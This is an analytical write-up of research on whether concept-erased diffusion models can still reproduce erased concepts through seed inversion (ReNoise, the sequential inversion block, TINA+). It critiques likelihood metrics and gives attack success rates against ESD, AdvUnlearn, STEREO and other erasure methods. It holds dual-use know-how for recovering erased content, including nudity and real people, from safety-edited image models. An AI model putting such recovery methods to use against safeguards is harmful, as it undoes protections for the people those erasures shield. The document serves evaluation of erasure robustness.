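Van Gogh's style may be an exception. AdvUnlearn and ESD resisted the prompt attack best there, and they also have the two lowest PSNR scores. UCE, SPM and AC, which the attack defeated in 72% to 96% of attempts, score within 0.05 dB of the original model. So models that erase the style more strongly might tend to reconstruct it less well. But six models are too few to rely on, and the pattern depends partly on AdvUnlearn's score, which changed between versions of the paper. Rusanovsky and colleagues gave it as 27.61 dB in their December 2024 preprint, the same as the original model's, and as 27.17 dB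 in the published version. The classifier found the style in 88% of pictures for every model, despite the differences in PSNR.

### What the tester must already hold

Rusanovsky and colleagues say they "do not propose an attack on concept erasing methods". They list as a limitation that their procedure needs white-box access, meaning the erased model's weights and the ability to run the model backwards. The procedure also needs a captioned picture of the erased concept, and someone who already has a picture of a church, for example, gains little when the model reproduces it with slightly blurred bricks.

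An adversarial prompt that gets past the erasure can produce new pictures, whereas a recovered seed, used with its own caption, reconstructs the picture it came from. Testing with recovered seeds is better suited to an auditor who has the model's files and wants to know what the weights can still produce. It doesn't measure how often users of a web service will encounter the concept, because they can type prompts but not supply seeds.

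A tester doesn't need access to the erased model's weights if they can start the model from a chosen seed. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests erasure with several kinds of input, includes a variant in which the tester inverts the picture on a surrogate, a standard model with the same architecture, and passes the resulting seed to the erased model. This still requires a picture, and according to *M-ErasureBench* the inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". Part of what the erased model generates may therefore come from the picture, through the seed.

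## How likely the recovered seeds are

A recovered seed is evidence that erasure failed only if the model might start from such a seed in ordinary use. Rusanovsky and colleagues judge this by the seed NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the seed under the standard normal distribution. They conclude that the seeds of erased concepts are about as likely as those of unrelated pictures. This conclusion rests on a measure that depends only on the seed's length as a vector.

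### The formula

A seed z is a list of k = 16,384 independent numbers, so its probability density is the product of k one-dimensional normal densities:

p(z) = (2π)^(−k/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2)

Here ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and its square root ‖z‖ is the length of the seed. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives

NLL(z) = (k/2) ln 2π + ‖z‖²/2

The first term is 8,192 × 1.8379 = 15,056 for every seed. Only the second term varies. It grows with the seed's length, so longer seeds have a higher NLL, which means a lower density.

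In a random seed, each squared entry has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The sum ‖z‖² therefore has a mean of 16,384 and a variance of 32,768, and half of it has a mean of 8,192 and a standard deviation of √8,192 = 90.5. Random seeds therefore have an average NLL of 15,056 + 8,192 = 23,248, with the same standard deviation. Nearly all of them have a length ‖z‖ between 126 and 130.

### Why the seed with the best score is a bad seed

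The seed with the highest density is the one whose entries are all zero. To see what such seeds produce, Rusanovsky and colleagues took a random seed, rescaled it to several lengths and generated a picture from each version with the prompt "cat". The formula gives these values:

| Length of the seed | NLL | Standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,056 | 90.5 below |
| 100 | 20,056 | 35.3 below |
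| 128 | 23,248 | 0 |
| 150 | 26,306 | 33.8 above |
| 180 | 31,256 | 88.5 above |

The all-zero seed has the lowest NLL of any seed, but it produced a poor image. Rusanovsky and colleagues explain that the model trained on random normal samples and almost certainly never received an all-zero input.

Random sampling never produces the most likely seed, for the same reason that nobody will ever see a bent coin land heads 1,000 times in a row. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 1,000 heads is the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses. However, vastly more sequences have about 600 heads. Each of those is less likely on its own, but together they account for nearly all the probability.

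For seeds, volume takes the place of the number of sequences. The density at a length of 100 is e^3,192 times higher than at 128, because (128² − 100²)/2 = 3,192. But a thin shell with a radius of 100 has only (100/128)^16,383, or about e^−4,044, times the volume of an equally thin shell with a radius of 128. Multiplying the two factors gives e^−852, so a random seed is roughly 10^370 times less likely to fall in the shell at 100 than in the one at 128.

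Nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell of seeds with a length of about 128, which statisticians call the typical set. A plausible seed should therefore have an NLL close to 23,248, and a value far below that is as suspicious as one far above it. This is why Rusanovsky and colleagues compare the NLLs of recovered seeds with those of random seeds, rather than using the NLL as an absolute score.

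### From NLL to relative distance

The comparison uses the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), which measures how far apart two collections of numbers are. If each collection is a heap of earth spread along a line, the EMD is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. For two collections of equal size, it is the average gap between their numbers when both are sorted and paired in order.

Suppose three random seeds have NLLs of 23,150, 23,250 and 23,350, and the seeds of three church pictures have NLLs of 22,600, 22,700 and 22,800. Paired from lowest to highest, the values differ by 550 each time, so the EMD is 550. If the seeds of three unrelated photographs have NLLs of 22,850, 22,950 and 23,050, their EMD from the random seeds is 300.

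The relative distance divides the first result by the second:

d_N(E, R) = EMD(NLL of E, NLL of random seeds) / EMD(NLL of R, NLL of random seeds)

E stands for the seeds of the concept images and R for those of the COCO reference photographs. In the example, d_N is 550/300 = 1.83.

Rusanovsky and colleagues hope for a high value, which they take to mean that erasure moved the concept to unlikely seeds while other images kept likely ones. A value near 1 means the concept's seeds are about as likely as those of other images. A value below 1 means the concept's seeds are closer to random noise than the reference seeds are, which they take as a sign "that something is wrong with the model".

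### Two oddities in the printed numbers

The distances in the paper's supplement are far too large to be average gaps between NLLs. For the original model and churches, Rusanovsky and colleagues report distances of 413,700 for the concept and 201,000 for the reference images, but the NLLs they plot for recovered seeds are between about 21,000 and 26,500.

The numbers make sense if they are averages of squared gaps. For two bell-shaped distributions, the average squared gap is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For one model that EraseDiff had edited to erase nudity, Rusanovsky and colleagues report NLLs with a mean of 24,400 and a standard deviation of 486 for the concept's seeds, and 24,900 and 335 for the reference seeds. The average squared gaps from random seeds are then about 1.48 million and 2.78 million, respectively. The supplement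 lists 1,565,200 and 2,896,000, and rounding the means to the nearest hundred can explain the difference.

The church row supports the same explanation. The supplement gives a distance of only 39,400 between the concept's seeds and the reference seeds. If these were ordinary distances, two sets 39,400 apart could not differ by 212,700 in their distance from a third set. The square roots of the three reported values are 643, 448 and 198, which are possible as ordinary distances between three sets.

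So the published d_N appears to be a ratio of squares, although the formula in the paper contains no square. Squaring keeps the models in the same order but exaggerates the differences between them. The original model's score of 2.06 on churches corresponds to seeds that are 1.44 times as far from normal as the reference seeds.

The other oddity is that the paper gives two values for the highest score, which is for ESD on parachutes. The main text has 2.49, while the supplement has 2.43, which matches the printed distances (386.0/159.1). A figure in the paper illustrates d_N with invented distributions, one of which also scores 2.49, so a mix-up is likely. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusions.

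### The scores

The table gives d_N from the published supplement. A dash marks a combination that Rusanovsky and colleagues did not test.

| Model | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck | Tench | Van Gogh | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.06 | 2.17 | 1.98 | 0.52 | 1.76 | 1.37 |
| ESD | 2.00 | 2.43 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| FMN | 1.96 | 2.12 | 1.83 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
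| SPM | 2.01 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 0.50 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.90 | 2.15 | 1.84 | 0.52 | 1.54 | 1.34 |
| SalUn | 1.78 | 1.77 | 1.71 | 0.49 | – | 1.39 |
| EraseDiff | 1.89 | 2.04 | 1.71 | 0.47 | – | 0.54 |
| Scissorhands | 2.17 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | – | 0.80 |
| UCE | – | – | – | – | 1.51 | 1.37 |
| AC | – | – | – | – | 1.70 | – |

On parachutes, the erased models score between 1.77 and 2.43, a range that includes the original model's 2.17. The original model scores only 0.52 on tench, so the concepts differ in d_N even before erasure. A score therefore means little until it is compared with the original model's score for the same concept. Without that comparison, the rule above could suggest that erasure had made parachutes somewhat less likely.

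The score also depends on the generator and the inversion method. On Flux, with its own inversion method, parachutes score 0.59 before erasure and 0.75 after editing with UCE. Parachute scores from two unedited models would fall on opposite sides of a fixed threshold such as 1.

Of the 42 erased models, 30 have a lower d_N than the original model, 9 have a higher one and 3 have the same. If erasure had made the concepts' seeds unlikely, most of the scores should have risen. This supports the claim by Rusanovsky and colleagues that erasure did not make the concept's seeds notably less likely than those of other images.

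Small differences between methods are probably noise. AdvUnlearn's score on churches fell from 2.02 in the preprint by Rusanovsky and colleagues to 1.90 in the published version, and its score on Van Gogh rose from 1.33 to 1.54. Both changes are larger than the gaps between many of the methods.

The rise for tench with Scissorhands is harder to dismiss. The score nearly doubled, from 0.52 to 1.03, the largest increase in the table. Yet by the rule that a score of 1 means no effect, Scissorhands would seem to have had no effect.

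### What the ratio hides

A ratio can stay the same or fall when both of its parts grow, as happened in two of the models that erased nudity. The table gives the square roots of the printed distances so that they are in the same units as the NLL.

| Model | Concept's seeds from normal | Reference seeds from normal | d_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 536 | 458 | 1.37 |
| EraseDiff | 1,251 | 1,702 | 0.54 |
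| Scissorhands | 1,446 | 1,614 | 0.80 |

EraseDiff more than doubled the distance of the concept's seeds from normal, to about 14 times the standard deviation of random seeds. The ratio d_N fell because the reference seeds moved even further. Had they stayed where they were, d_N would have been 7.4. EraseDiff's d_N is the lowest for this concept, but that doesn't necessarily mean it erased the least.

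In these two models, a low d_N is a sign of broad damage. Ordinary photographs can now be reproduced only from seeds that random sampling would never produce. Scissorhands had also harmed ordinary pictures when it erased churches. It is worth reporting the two distances separately, because an auditor who sees only d_N cannot tell such a model from one that erasure barely changed.

The recovered seeds are unusual even without erasure. In the original model, the NLL of the reference seeds differs from the average for random seeds by about 458, or five standard deviations, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The concept's seeds are therefore likely only in comparison with other recovered seeds, which are themselves atypical. The deviation is small in practice, though. A seed whose NLL is 458 below average has a length of 124.4, only 3% shorter than usual, and the model still reproduces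 pictures well from such seeds.

The distance also has no sign, so seeds that are too short and seeds that are too long can be equally far from normal, although the short ones have higher density. Rusanovsky and colleagues read a high d_N as meaning unlikely seeds, which is right when the seeds are too long, as they are in the EraseDiff model above. But the NLLs they plot for the original model are roughly 21,000 to 23,000, so its seeds tend to be too short. They also report an NLL of 23,050 for a single church picture in an erased model, slightly below the average for random seeds. If the church seeds as a group are also too short, a d_N of 2 means they have higher density than the reference seeds. It would then be misleading to call them "unlikely", though they would still be less typical.

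The seeds of the Van Gogh pictures seem to lie on the opposite side of normal from the reference seeds. In the original model, they are 578 from normal and the reference seeds are 435 from it, yet the two groups are 867 apart. This fits only if the seeds in one group are mostly too short and those in the other are mostly too long. Dividing one distance by the other therefore compares two different kinds of deviation.

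### Inversion favours ordinary lengths

Even a very unlikely seed can produce a picture whose recovered seed has an unremarkable NLL. Rusanovsky and colleagues generated a picture from a seed roughly a hundred times the usual length, with an NLL of about 80 million. They then inverted the picture and recovered a seed with an NLL of about 24,000, which generated a similar picture (PSNR 19.6 dB). A moderate NLL is therefore weak evidence that a picture came from an ordinary seed.

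Rusanovsky and colleagues answer that the PSNR reveals such cases, because a poor reconstruction means that the NLL belongs to some other picture. As evidence, they cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result in a model that had erased churches. Shuffling raised the seed's NLL from 23,050 to 23,890, and the PSNR was only 15 dB, so the two measures together can detect a strange picture. Ordinary church pictures pass both, but as the scores above show, they also pass in models that damage almost everything else.

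The inversion settings also affect the NLL. It dropped sharply with more rounds of refinement in ReNoise, which Rusanovsky and colleagues say makes the likelihood harder to analyse. They do not mention whether they turned on ReNoise's option for making the predicted noise closer to normally distributed.

### A normal length does not make normal noise

The NLL depends only on a seed's length, so a patterned seed can have the same NLL as random noise. A seed whose 16,384 entries are all equal to 1 has a length of exactly 128 and an NLL of 23,248, the average for random seeds. Sorting a random seed's entries from lowest to highest would also produce a smooth gradient without changing the NLL.

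Recovered seeds contain patterns. In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) inverted pictures generated from known seeds and compared each recovered seed with the true one. They measured the correlations between entries within small patches and averaged the 20 strongest. On SDXL the average was 0.04 for true seeds, 0.16 for recovered seeds and 0.64 for the clean latents. The effect varies between models. A small latent model trained on faces showed hardly any excess correlation, while DeepFloyd IF, which works directly on pixels, reached 0.50.

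The recovered seeds vary less than true noise, especially in plain areas of the image such as sky or a bare wall. On SDXL, their standard deviation was 0.87 in plain areas and 0.96 in more detailed ones, compared with 1 for true noise. Staniszewski and colleagues trace this to the start of the inversion, when the latent is still almost free of noise and the network predicts noise that is too uniform in plain areas. Most of the error arises in the first 10% of the steps.

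This could partly explain why the concepts differ in d_N before any erasure. If so, smooth parachute pictures should have shorter seeds than an average photograph, and heavily textured Van Gogh pictures should have longer ones. The original model's distances match both predictions, although churches, which have a lot of textured brickwork, fit less well. To that extent, d_N measures how smooth a picture is, which is unrelated to whether a model retains the concept.

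The leftover pattern also affects what the model draws. Staniszewski and colleagues generated new pictures from both the true and the recovered seeds, using a different prompt from the original. On DeepFloyd IF, the pictures from true seeds had a similarity of 0.27 to the original prompt, and those from recovered seeds had 0.35, so the recovered seeds had kept more of the original picture's content. Nothing had been erased from these models, but the result supports the concern that a recovered seed carries part of its picture into an erased model.

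ReNoise only partly solves the problem. In a comparison on SDXL with 2,000 generated pictures, it lowered the average correlation from 0.16 to between 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.08 for random noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues also used ReNoise, so their seeds probably contain similar patterns, though these may be stronger or weaker in Stable Diffusion v1.4 than in SDXL.

Staniszewski and colleagues got better results with a simpler repair. They skipped the first 4% of the inversion steps and instead mixed random noise into the clean latent, using the same formula as in training. This reduced the correlation to 0.09 but also lowered the PSNR from 27.6 to 25.7 dB. In TINA+, the extended version of their method, Xiang and colleagues also start from a partly noised latent. They add a penalty for latents whose squared length falls far below the value expected at that noise level, which penalizes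 unusually high density. The penalty depends only on the length, and Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to enforce the full normal distribution.

The same problem occurs outside concept erasure. *InpaintSLat* (2026) searches for starting noise that makes a 3D generator keep one part of an object while it redraws the rest. As the search ran longer, the noise drifted further from a normal distribution and the redrawn part became more distorted, although the preserved part still looked right. To correct this, *InpaintSLat* penalises deviations in the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of the noise entries. These four statistics describe how the values are distributed but not where they are, so the sorted seed above would pass. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) describes an earlier correction for DDIM inversion that includes a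 penalty on autocorrelation, the correlation between a latent and a shifted copy of itself. This kind of check would reject the sorted seed, because each of its entries is almost equal to the next.

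## Many different seeds for the same image

If a church picture had only one seed, a developer might try to erase it by changing what the model generates from that seed and its close neighbours. Rusanovsky and colleagues searched for distant seeds that lead to the same picture and found as many as they looked for. They suggest that complete erasure therefore "may be intractable". However, the variety among these seeds comes mainly from the image decoder, which erasure does not change.

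Here, the separation between two seeds is their cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for seeds that point the same way and 1 for seeds at right angles. Two independent random seeds almost always have a cosine distance within about 0.02 of 1.

### Where a second seed can come from

With the model and prompt fixed, each clean latent normally has only one seed, so Xiang and colleagues call an image's starting noise "unique". They encode the image once, which gives a single clean latent. A tester who wants a second, distant seed needs another clean latent that decodes to nearly the same picture.

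Rusanovsky and colleagues first tried two easy ways to get different seeds for the same image. Stable Diffusion's encoder outputs a normal distribution of latents for each image, and people usually take its mean. They instead drew ten latents from the distribution. These reproduced the image accurately, but the distribution is so narrow that the ten resulting seeds were only about 0.00001 apart in cosine distance. Then they added strong random noise to each latent, which moved the seeds 0.80 apart but ruined the picture. The PSNR fell to 13.1 dB, which means a typical error of 22% of the brightness range.

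### The sequential inversion block

Their solution, the sequential inversion block, starts from an unrelated picture, which they call a support image. Suppose the target is a church and the support image is a COCO photograph of a kitchen. The procedure has three steps:

1. Encode the kitchen, then adjust the latent until the decoder reproduces the kitchen as closely as possible.
2. Starting from this latent, keep adjusting, but now make the decoder's output match the church.
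3. Invert the resulting clean latent through the erased model to get a seed.

With I_s for the support image and I_q for the target, the first two steps are

z_0^(s) = argmin_z ‖Dec(z) − I_s‖, starting from Enc(I_s)

z_0^(s→q) = argmin_z ‖Dec(z) − I_q‖, starting from z_0^(s)

Another support image gives another starting point and, in the end, another seed for the same church.

A toy decoder shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the latent is two numbers, a and b, and the decoder produces a single pixel of brightness a + 0.01b. With a target brightness of 0.5, gradient descent from (0.2, 3) ends near (0.47, 3.00), and from (0.2, −3) it ends near (0.53, −3.00). Both latents decode to 0.5 but are about 6 units apart, because b hardly affects the brightness and so gradient descent hardly changes it. A real latent probably has many such directions, and the kitchen's values in those directions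 can remain after the second step.

The latents may not decode to exactly the same picture. In examples from an ESD model, Rusanovsky and colleagues saw slight differences in background texture, blurriness and small details such as shirt buttons and a fish's fins.

They also tried starting the search from random latents instead of support images. For the image they tested, this gave an excellent PSNR of 31.9 dB, but the seeds were only 0.54 apart, so they judged this approach worse. There is no natural threshold for calling seeds "distinct", and the distance between them depends on where the search starts.

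### Results

For each concept, Rusanovsky and colleagues chose five target images at random and found at least ten seeds for each. The table gives the mean PSNR and the share of regenerated pictures in which the classifier found the concept. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

| Model | Church | Tench | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.96 dB, 88% | 27.41 dB, 50% | 23.22 dB, 94% |
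| ESD | 23.08 dB, 86% | 27.74 dB, 46% | 22.84 dB, 90% |
| FMN | 23.15 dB, 86% | 27.57 dB, 58% | 23.30 dB, 92% |
| SPM | 22.92 dB, 86% | 27.40 dB, 54% | 23.13 dB, 90% |
| AdvUnlearn | 22.99 dB, 88% | 27.07 dB, 42% | 23.03 dB, 90% |
| SalUn | 23.10 dB, 86% | 28.03 dB, 50% | – |
| EraseDiff | 23.29 dB, 90% | 28.18 dB, 58% | – |
| Scissorhands | 23.51 dB, 94% | 28.34 dB, 58% | – |
| UCE | – | – | 23.09 dB, 94% |
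| AC | – | – | 23.28 dB, 92% |

The results are similar for the other concepts. For garbage trucks, the original model scores 23.84 dB and the erased models score 22.91 to 24.24 dB. For parachutes, the original model scores 28.06 dB and the erased models 27.60 to 29.43 dB. For nudity, the original model scores 29.49 dB and the erased models 28.74 to 30.34 dB.

These copies are clearly worse than those from a single, unconstrained inversion. On churches, the original model's PSNR fell from 28.7 to 23.0 dB, which means the squared error nearly quadrupled. For churches, garbage trucks and Van Gogh, every model scores below Rusanovsky and colleagues' own 25 dB threshold, although they call the reconstructions high-quality. They suspect that a search for many seeds inevitably does worse than a search for one.

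The original model's detection rate on tench also dropped, from 78% to 50%. With only five targets, each accounts for about 20 percentage points, so two fish that the classifier never recognises would limit every model to about 60%. AdvUnlearn's 42% is the lowest rate in the table, but it was 52% in the preprint, where the tench rates ranged from 46% to 58%.

Erasure made no consistent difference. Across all six concepts, 15 of the 42 erased models have a lower detection rate than the original model, 12 have a higher one and 15 have the same. PSNR is higher than the original's in 27 of the 42. Scissorhands has the highest PSNR on all five concepts it was meant to erase, despite the damage it did to the model's ordinary pictures.

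The distances between seeds barely change between models either. They average 0.62 or 0.63 for churches, 0.73 or 0.74 for tench and 0.61 for Van Gogh. This is to be expected, because the block's first two steps use only the encoder and decoder, which all these models share, so every model inverts the same kind of clean latents.

Some of the seeds are also less typical than those from ordinary inversion. The reported distances for Van Gogh in the original model imply an average seed length of about 133, roughly seven standard deviations above that of a random seed, and d_N rose from 1.76 to 4.89.

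### The sphere around the first seed

Rusanovsky and colleagues then measured how far the new seeds lie from the seed that ordinary inversion finds for the same target. In one example, the distances have a mean of 152.14 and a standard deviation of 2.72. Over all targets, the standard deviation averages 2% of the mean. They conclude that the new seeds very probably lie on a sphere centred on the seed from ordinary inversion.

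The numbers are right, but high-dimensional geometry produces most of the pattern. Random seeds all have lengths close to 128, with a variance of only about 0.5 according to *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (2023). If two seeds a and b both have length 128 and a cosine distance of 0.7, then

‖a − b‖² = 2 × 128² × 0.7 = 22,938

and they are 151.5 apart. The straight-line distance therefore contains almost no information beyond the cosine distance. The same formula comes close to the average distances that Rusanovsky and colleagues report for the original model:

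| Concept | Cosine distance | Predicted distance at length 128 | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.61 | 141.4 | 146.9 |
| Church | 0.63 | 143.7 | 147.3 |
| Garbage truck | 0.71 | 152.5 | 155.7 |
| Tench | 0.74 | 155.7 | 157.0 |
| Parachute | 0.80 | 161.9 | 162.6 |

The reported distances are slightly larger because the seeds are slightly longer than 128, most of all for Van Gogh and churches.

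Near-constant distances are also unsurprising. The difference between two independent random seeds has entries with a variance of 2, so its length is about √2 × 128 = 181, with a standard deviation of 1. Practically all random seeds therefore lie in a thin shell of radius 181 around any given one. This shell's thickness is 0.6% of its radius, compared with 2% for the shell Rusanovsky and colleagues found.

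The first seed does not seem to be a special centre either. If the new seeds lay 152 from it in unrelated directions, they would be about √2 × 152 = 215 from each other. In a larger search, Rusanovsky and colleagues found 1,000 seeds for one picture of a garbage truck in an ESD model. Their mean pairwise cosine distance was 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a minimum of 0.56. For seeds of length 128, that mean corresponds to a distance of about 153, well below 215. The comparison is rough, since the 152.14 may come from another picture, but it suggests that all the seeds, including the first, are about equally far from one another.

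Geometry alone doesn't explain why the cosine distances are 0.6 to 0.8 instead of 1. The seeds have something in common, as expected of seeds that lead to the same picture. Part of what they share may be the trace of the picture that inversion tends to leave in a seed.

### Does this make erasure intractable?

Rusanovsky and colleagues base their suggestion on the "vast space" of latents that can generate images of an erased concept. They stopped at 1,000 seeds for the garbage truck and suspect there are more. There very likely are, but the same would be true of a model from which nothing had been erased, and the original model's results support this.

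The decoder also limits what we can learn about the erased weights from the seeds. According to *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025), developers usually train the encoder and decoder first, freeze them, and then train the diffusion model on the latents as generic data points. The paper is about privacy attacks, but its argument that inversion should account for the decoder's geometry applies here too. If the decoder turns a thousand different latents into roughly the same image of a truck, a one-to-one sampler will provide a thousand seeds for that image, regardless of what the U-Net has learned about trucks.

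A long list of seeds also doesn't show how much of seed space they represent. One can list 1,000 different numbers between −1 and 1, where 68% of standard normal draws land, or above 10, where about one in 10^23 does. Constructing ten or even a thousand seeds per picture therefore doesn't show whether they come from a large region or a tiny one. To estimate the region's size, one would have to draw seeds at random, or at least measure how far each constructed seed can move before the truck disappears.

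A developer also does not have to deal with seeds one at a time, because a change to the weights affects what the model generates from all of them. ESD's single edit already keeps churches out of most pictures that start from random seeds. The difficulty of erasure depends on whether such an edit can remove the concept thoroughly enough without spoiling other pictures, which has little to do with the number of seeds per picture.

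### Would remapping the seeds be enough?

Rusanovsky and colleagues leave for future work whether forgetting the target requires changing the model so that none of these seeds produces a picture resembling it, and whether that change would be enough.

Remapping a list of known seeds would not be enough. As long as the sampler remains one-to-one and can reach every clean latent, the church's latent still has a seed in a new place. In the one-dimensional example with the faulty noise estimate, the seed also moved, and inversion found it. A tester who ran the sequential inversion block again on the remapped model could therefore expect to find new seeds. Remapping would help only if the new seeds were very unlikely, and even then it would remove one picture of a church, and the model could still generate others.

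Erasure doesn't have to remap every seed either. The definition of forgetting that Rusanovsky and colleagues use requires only a low likelihood, so seeds that random sampling almost never selects can stay as they are. This condition is very weak for a single picture, because even the original model has almost no chance of reproducing a particular church photograph from a random seed unless it has memorised that photograph. The condition is harder to meet when it covers all pictures of churches together, because an ordinary model prompted for a church generates one from most seeds.

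## Inversion without any text prompt

Rusanovsky and colleagues gave the erased model each picture's caption while they searched for its seed. The captions name the concept, and most erasure methods work by changing how the model responds to that name. A reconstruction may therefore fail because of the altered response to the word "church", even if the model can still draw one, or succeed with help from the caption. In TINA (text-free inversion attack), Xiang and colleagues remove the caption's influence by using the null text both to find the seed and to regenerate the picture.

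### Solving the exact step under the null text

TINA works through the steps from the clean latent to the seed. At each step the previous latent z_(t−1) is known, and the method looks for the z_t that best satisfies the exact DDIM relation. It does so by minimising the mismatch between the two sides:

L(z_t) = ‖C1 z_(t−1) + C2 ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) − z_t‖²

Standard DDIM inversion gives the first guess for z_t. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change to each of its 16,384 entries would affect L, and adjusts them all to lower L. The model's weights stay fixed. If L reaches zero, z_t is an exact inverse of the sampling step.

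In the one-dimensional example, the mismatch is 0.9428 + 0.1667 z_t − z_t. At the standard guess of 1.088 it equals 0.036, and gradient descent raises z_t until the mismatch reaches zero at 1.131. Repeated substitution, which ReNoise uses, gave the same answer. When the noise prediction is very sensitive to its input, repeated substitution can diverge while gradient descent can still converge. If the factor were −1.5 instead of 0.1667, every substitution would make the error 1.5 times larger. The squared mismatch (0.9428 − 2.5 z_t)² would still have its minimum at the exact solution, 0.377, and gradient descent with small steps would reach it. With a real network, gradient descent can also stall where the mismatch is small but not zero.

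Xiang and colleagues regenerate the pictures with the usual guidance strength of 7.5, but under the null text this setting has no effect. The prompted and unprompted predictions are then the same, so their difference is zero:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + 7.5 [ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)] = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

TINA therefore avoids the amplified errors that Mokady and colleagues found when they inverted with guidance. Avoiding them would help even on a model with no erased concepts.

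TINA's inversion solves DDIM steps, but its regeneration uses a linear multistep sampler, which combines the current noise prediction with earlier ones. Both samplers approximate the same ODE, so a seed for one nearly works for the other. However, even a perfect solution of every DDIM step would not guarantee a perfect copy, and some of TINA's failures may come from this remaining mismatch.

To measure the optimisation's contribution, Xiang and colleagues compared three versions on tench pictures and a model erased with ESD. Standard DDIM inversion with a text prompt had an attack success rate of 30%. TINA reached 46% when they stopped the optimisation too early and 70% when they let it run. They also tried EasyInv, a recent inversion method from photo editing, with the null text. It recovered tench in 24% of cases on the ESD model and 24% to 34% across five erasure methods, compared with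 68% to 78% for TINA. Dropping the prompt was therefore not enough by itself, and most of TINA's gain seems to come from solving each step accurately.

### Success rates on erased models

Xiang and colleagues tested TINA+ (August 2026), the later version of the method, on twelve erasure methods, each only on concepts it was designed to erase. They generated the target pictures with the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, 50 for each object and 50 for Van Gogh's style, following the protocol Zhang and colleagues used for UnlearnDiffAtk. The table lists results for UnlearnDiffAtk first and TINA+ second. MACE and RECE are two more erasure methods that edit the cross-attention layers. A dash marks a combination missing from the table in the TINA+ paper.

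| Erasure method | Church | Tench | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 98% / 92% | 100% / 82% | 56% / 70% |
| SPM | 94% / 90% | 88% / 78% | 88% / 74% |
| ESD | 66% / 90% | 46% / 64% | 32% / 60% |
| EraseDiff | 50% / 94% | 2% / 78% | – |
| SalUn | 68% / 90% | 12% / 72% | – |
| Scissorhands | 4% / 90% | 6% / 80% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 8% / 92% | 2% / 80% | 2% / 68% |
| STEREO | 10% / 78% | 2% / 66% | 0% / 46% |
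| AC | – | – | 77% / 72% |
| MACE | – | – | 56% / 72% |
| RECE | – | – | 64% / 72% |
| Average | 49.8% / 89.5% | 32.3% / 75.0% | 46.9% / 66.8% |

The averages are 39.3% and 79.3% for garbage trucks, 56.8% and 88.5% for parachutes, and 57.5% and 91.7% for nudity, though the two attacks used different numbers of pictures for nudity. The TINA+ rates there correspond to whole numbers out of 118, and the UnlearnDiffAtk rates to whole numbers out of 142. For three real people, TINA+ succeeded in 94% to 98% of cases on ESD models. On STEREO models it reached 46%, 64% and 94%, while every prompt attack scored 0%.

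A prompt attack can do better than TINA+ against weak erasure methods, as FMN's results on tench show. The large gaps are in TINA+'s favor and appear with hardened methods such as STEREO, against which UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds in 2% of attempts on tench and TINA+ in 66%.

These two numbers measure different abilities. UnlearnDiffAtk also starts from pictures of the concept, but it has to encode them in a few words. A seed has 16,384 free numbers, exactly as many as the clean latent it must reproduce, so it can encode the whole picture. The gap shows that STEREO blocks words much better than it blocks seeds, but not how much of the regenerated fish comes from the model.

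Textual inversion gives the attacker more freedom than a list of words, but less than a seed. On ESD models it recovered tench in 40% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 8%. On STEREO models the rates were 2% and 4%. Xiang and colleagues noticed that the Van Gogh test mostly produced portraits of the painter instead of pictures in his style. A learned embedding has to work with fresh random seeds and generate new pictures, which is harder than returning a picture the attacker already has.

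### The missing ceiling

A success rate of 75% on tench could mean either that erasure left the model unable to regenerate a quarter of the fish or that the classifier would miss a quarter of them in any model's reconstructions. Running TINA+ on the original model, and running the classifier on pictures that have only passed through the encoder and decoder, would show which. Xiang and colleagues don't report the success rate for either test. They made the encoder–decoder copies but used them only to judge how similar the regenerated pictures looked.

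AdvUnlearn's models are a fair substitute for the original model because they keep its U-Net. Under the null text, they can differ from it only in the embedding of the empty prompt. On these models, TINA+ succeeds in 92% of cases for churches and nudity, 88% for parachutes, 80% for tench and garbage trucks, and 68% for Van Gogh. The averages over all the erased models are within about five percentage points of these rates, so most of the failures would probably have happened without any erasure.

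A second substitute is the original model's detection rate in the ReNoise experiments by Rusanovsky and colleagues, which was 96% for churches, 78% for tench and 88% for Van Gogh. The church and tench rates are close to the AdvUnlearn rates, but the Van Gogh rate is 20 points higher. TINA+ evidently loses some brushwork for reasons unrelated to erasure, so its average of 66.8% on this style is a poor measure of how much of the style was erased.

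STEREO stands out on this measure. Its rates are 14 points below AdvUnlearn's on churches, tench and garbage trucks, 8 points below on parachutes and 22 points below on Van Gogh, but five points higher on nudity. With 50 pictures, chance alone moves a rate by six or seven points, so the result for any single object is inconclusive, but five of these six differences are in STEREO's favour. When TINA failed on Van Gogh pictures, the copies kept the composition but lost the brushwork and bold colours. Xiang and colleagues suggest two reasons. STEREO's adversarial training may have disturbed the model's internal image representations, and a style may be easier to disrupt because it is spread more widely through the weights. The second reason does not explain the lower rates on objects. STEREO may well have removed a little of what the other methods left in the model.

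### A transformer in place of the U-Net

PixArt, a text-to-image model built on a transformer, is the only newer architecture in these experiments. No erased versions were publicly available, so Xiang and colleagues made their own with ESD. They chose to erase parachutes because the original PixArt could not draw a tench. With ordinary prompts, the erased model produced no parachutes that the classifier recognised, but with seeds from TINA+ it produced recognisable parachutes in 42 of 50 cases (84%). TINA+ reached the same rate on parachutes with ESD and Stable Diffusion v1.4.

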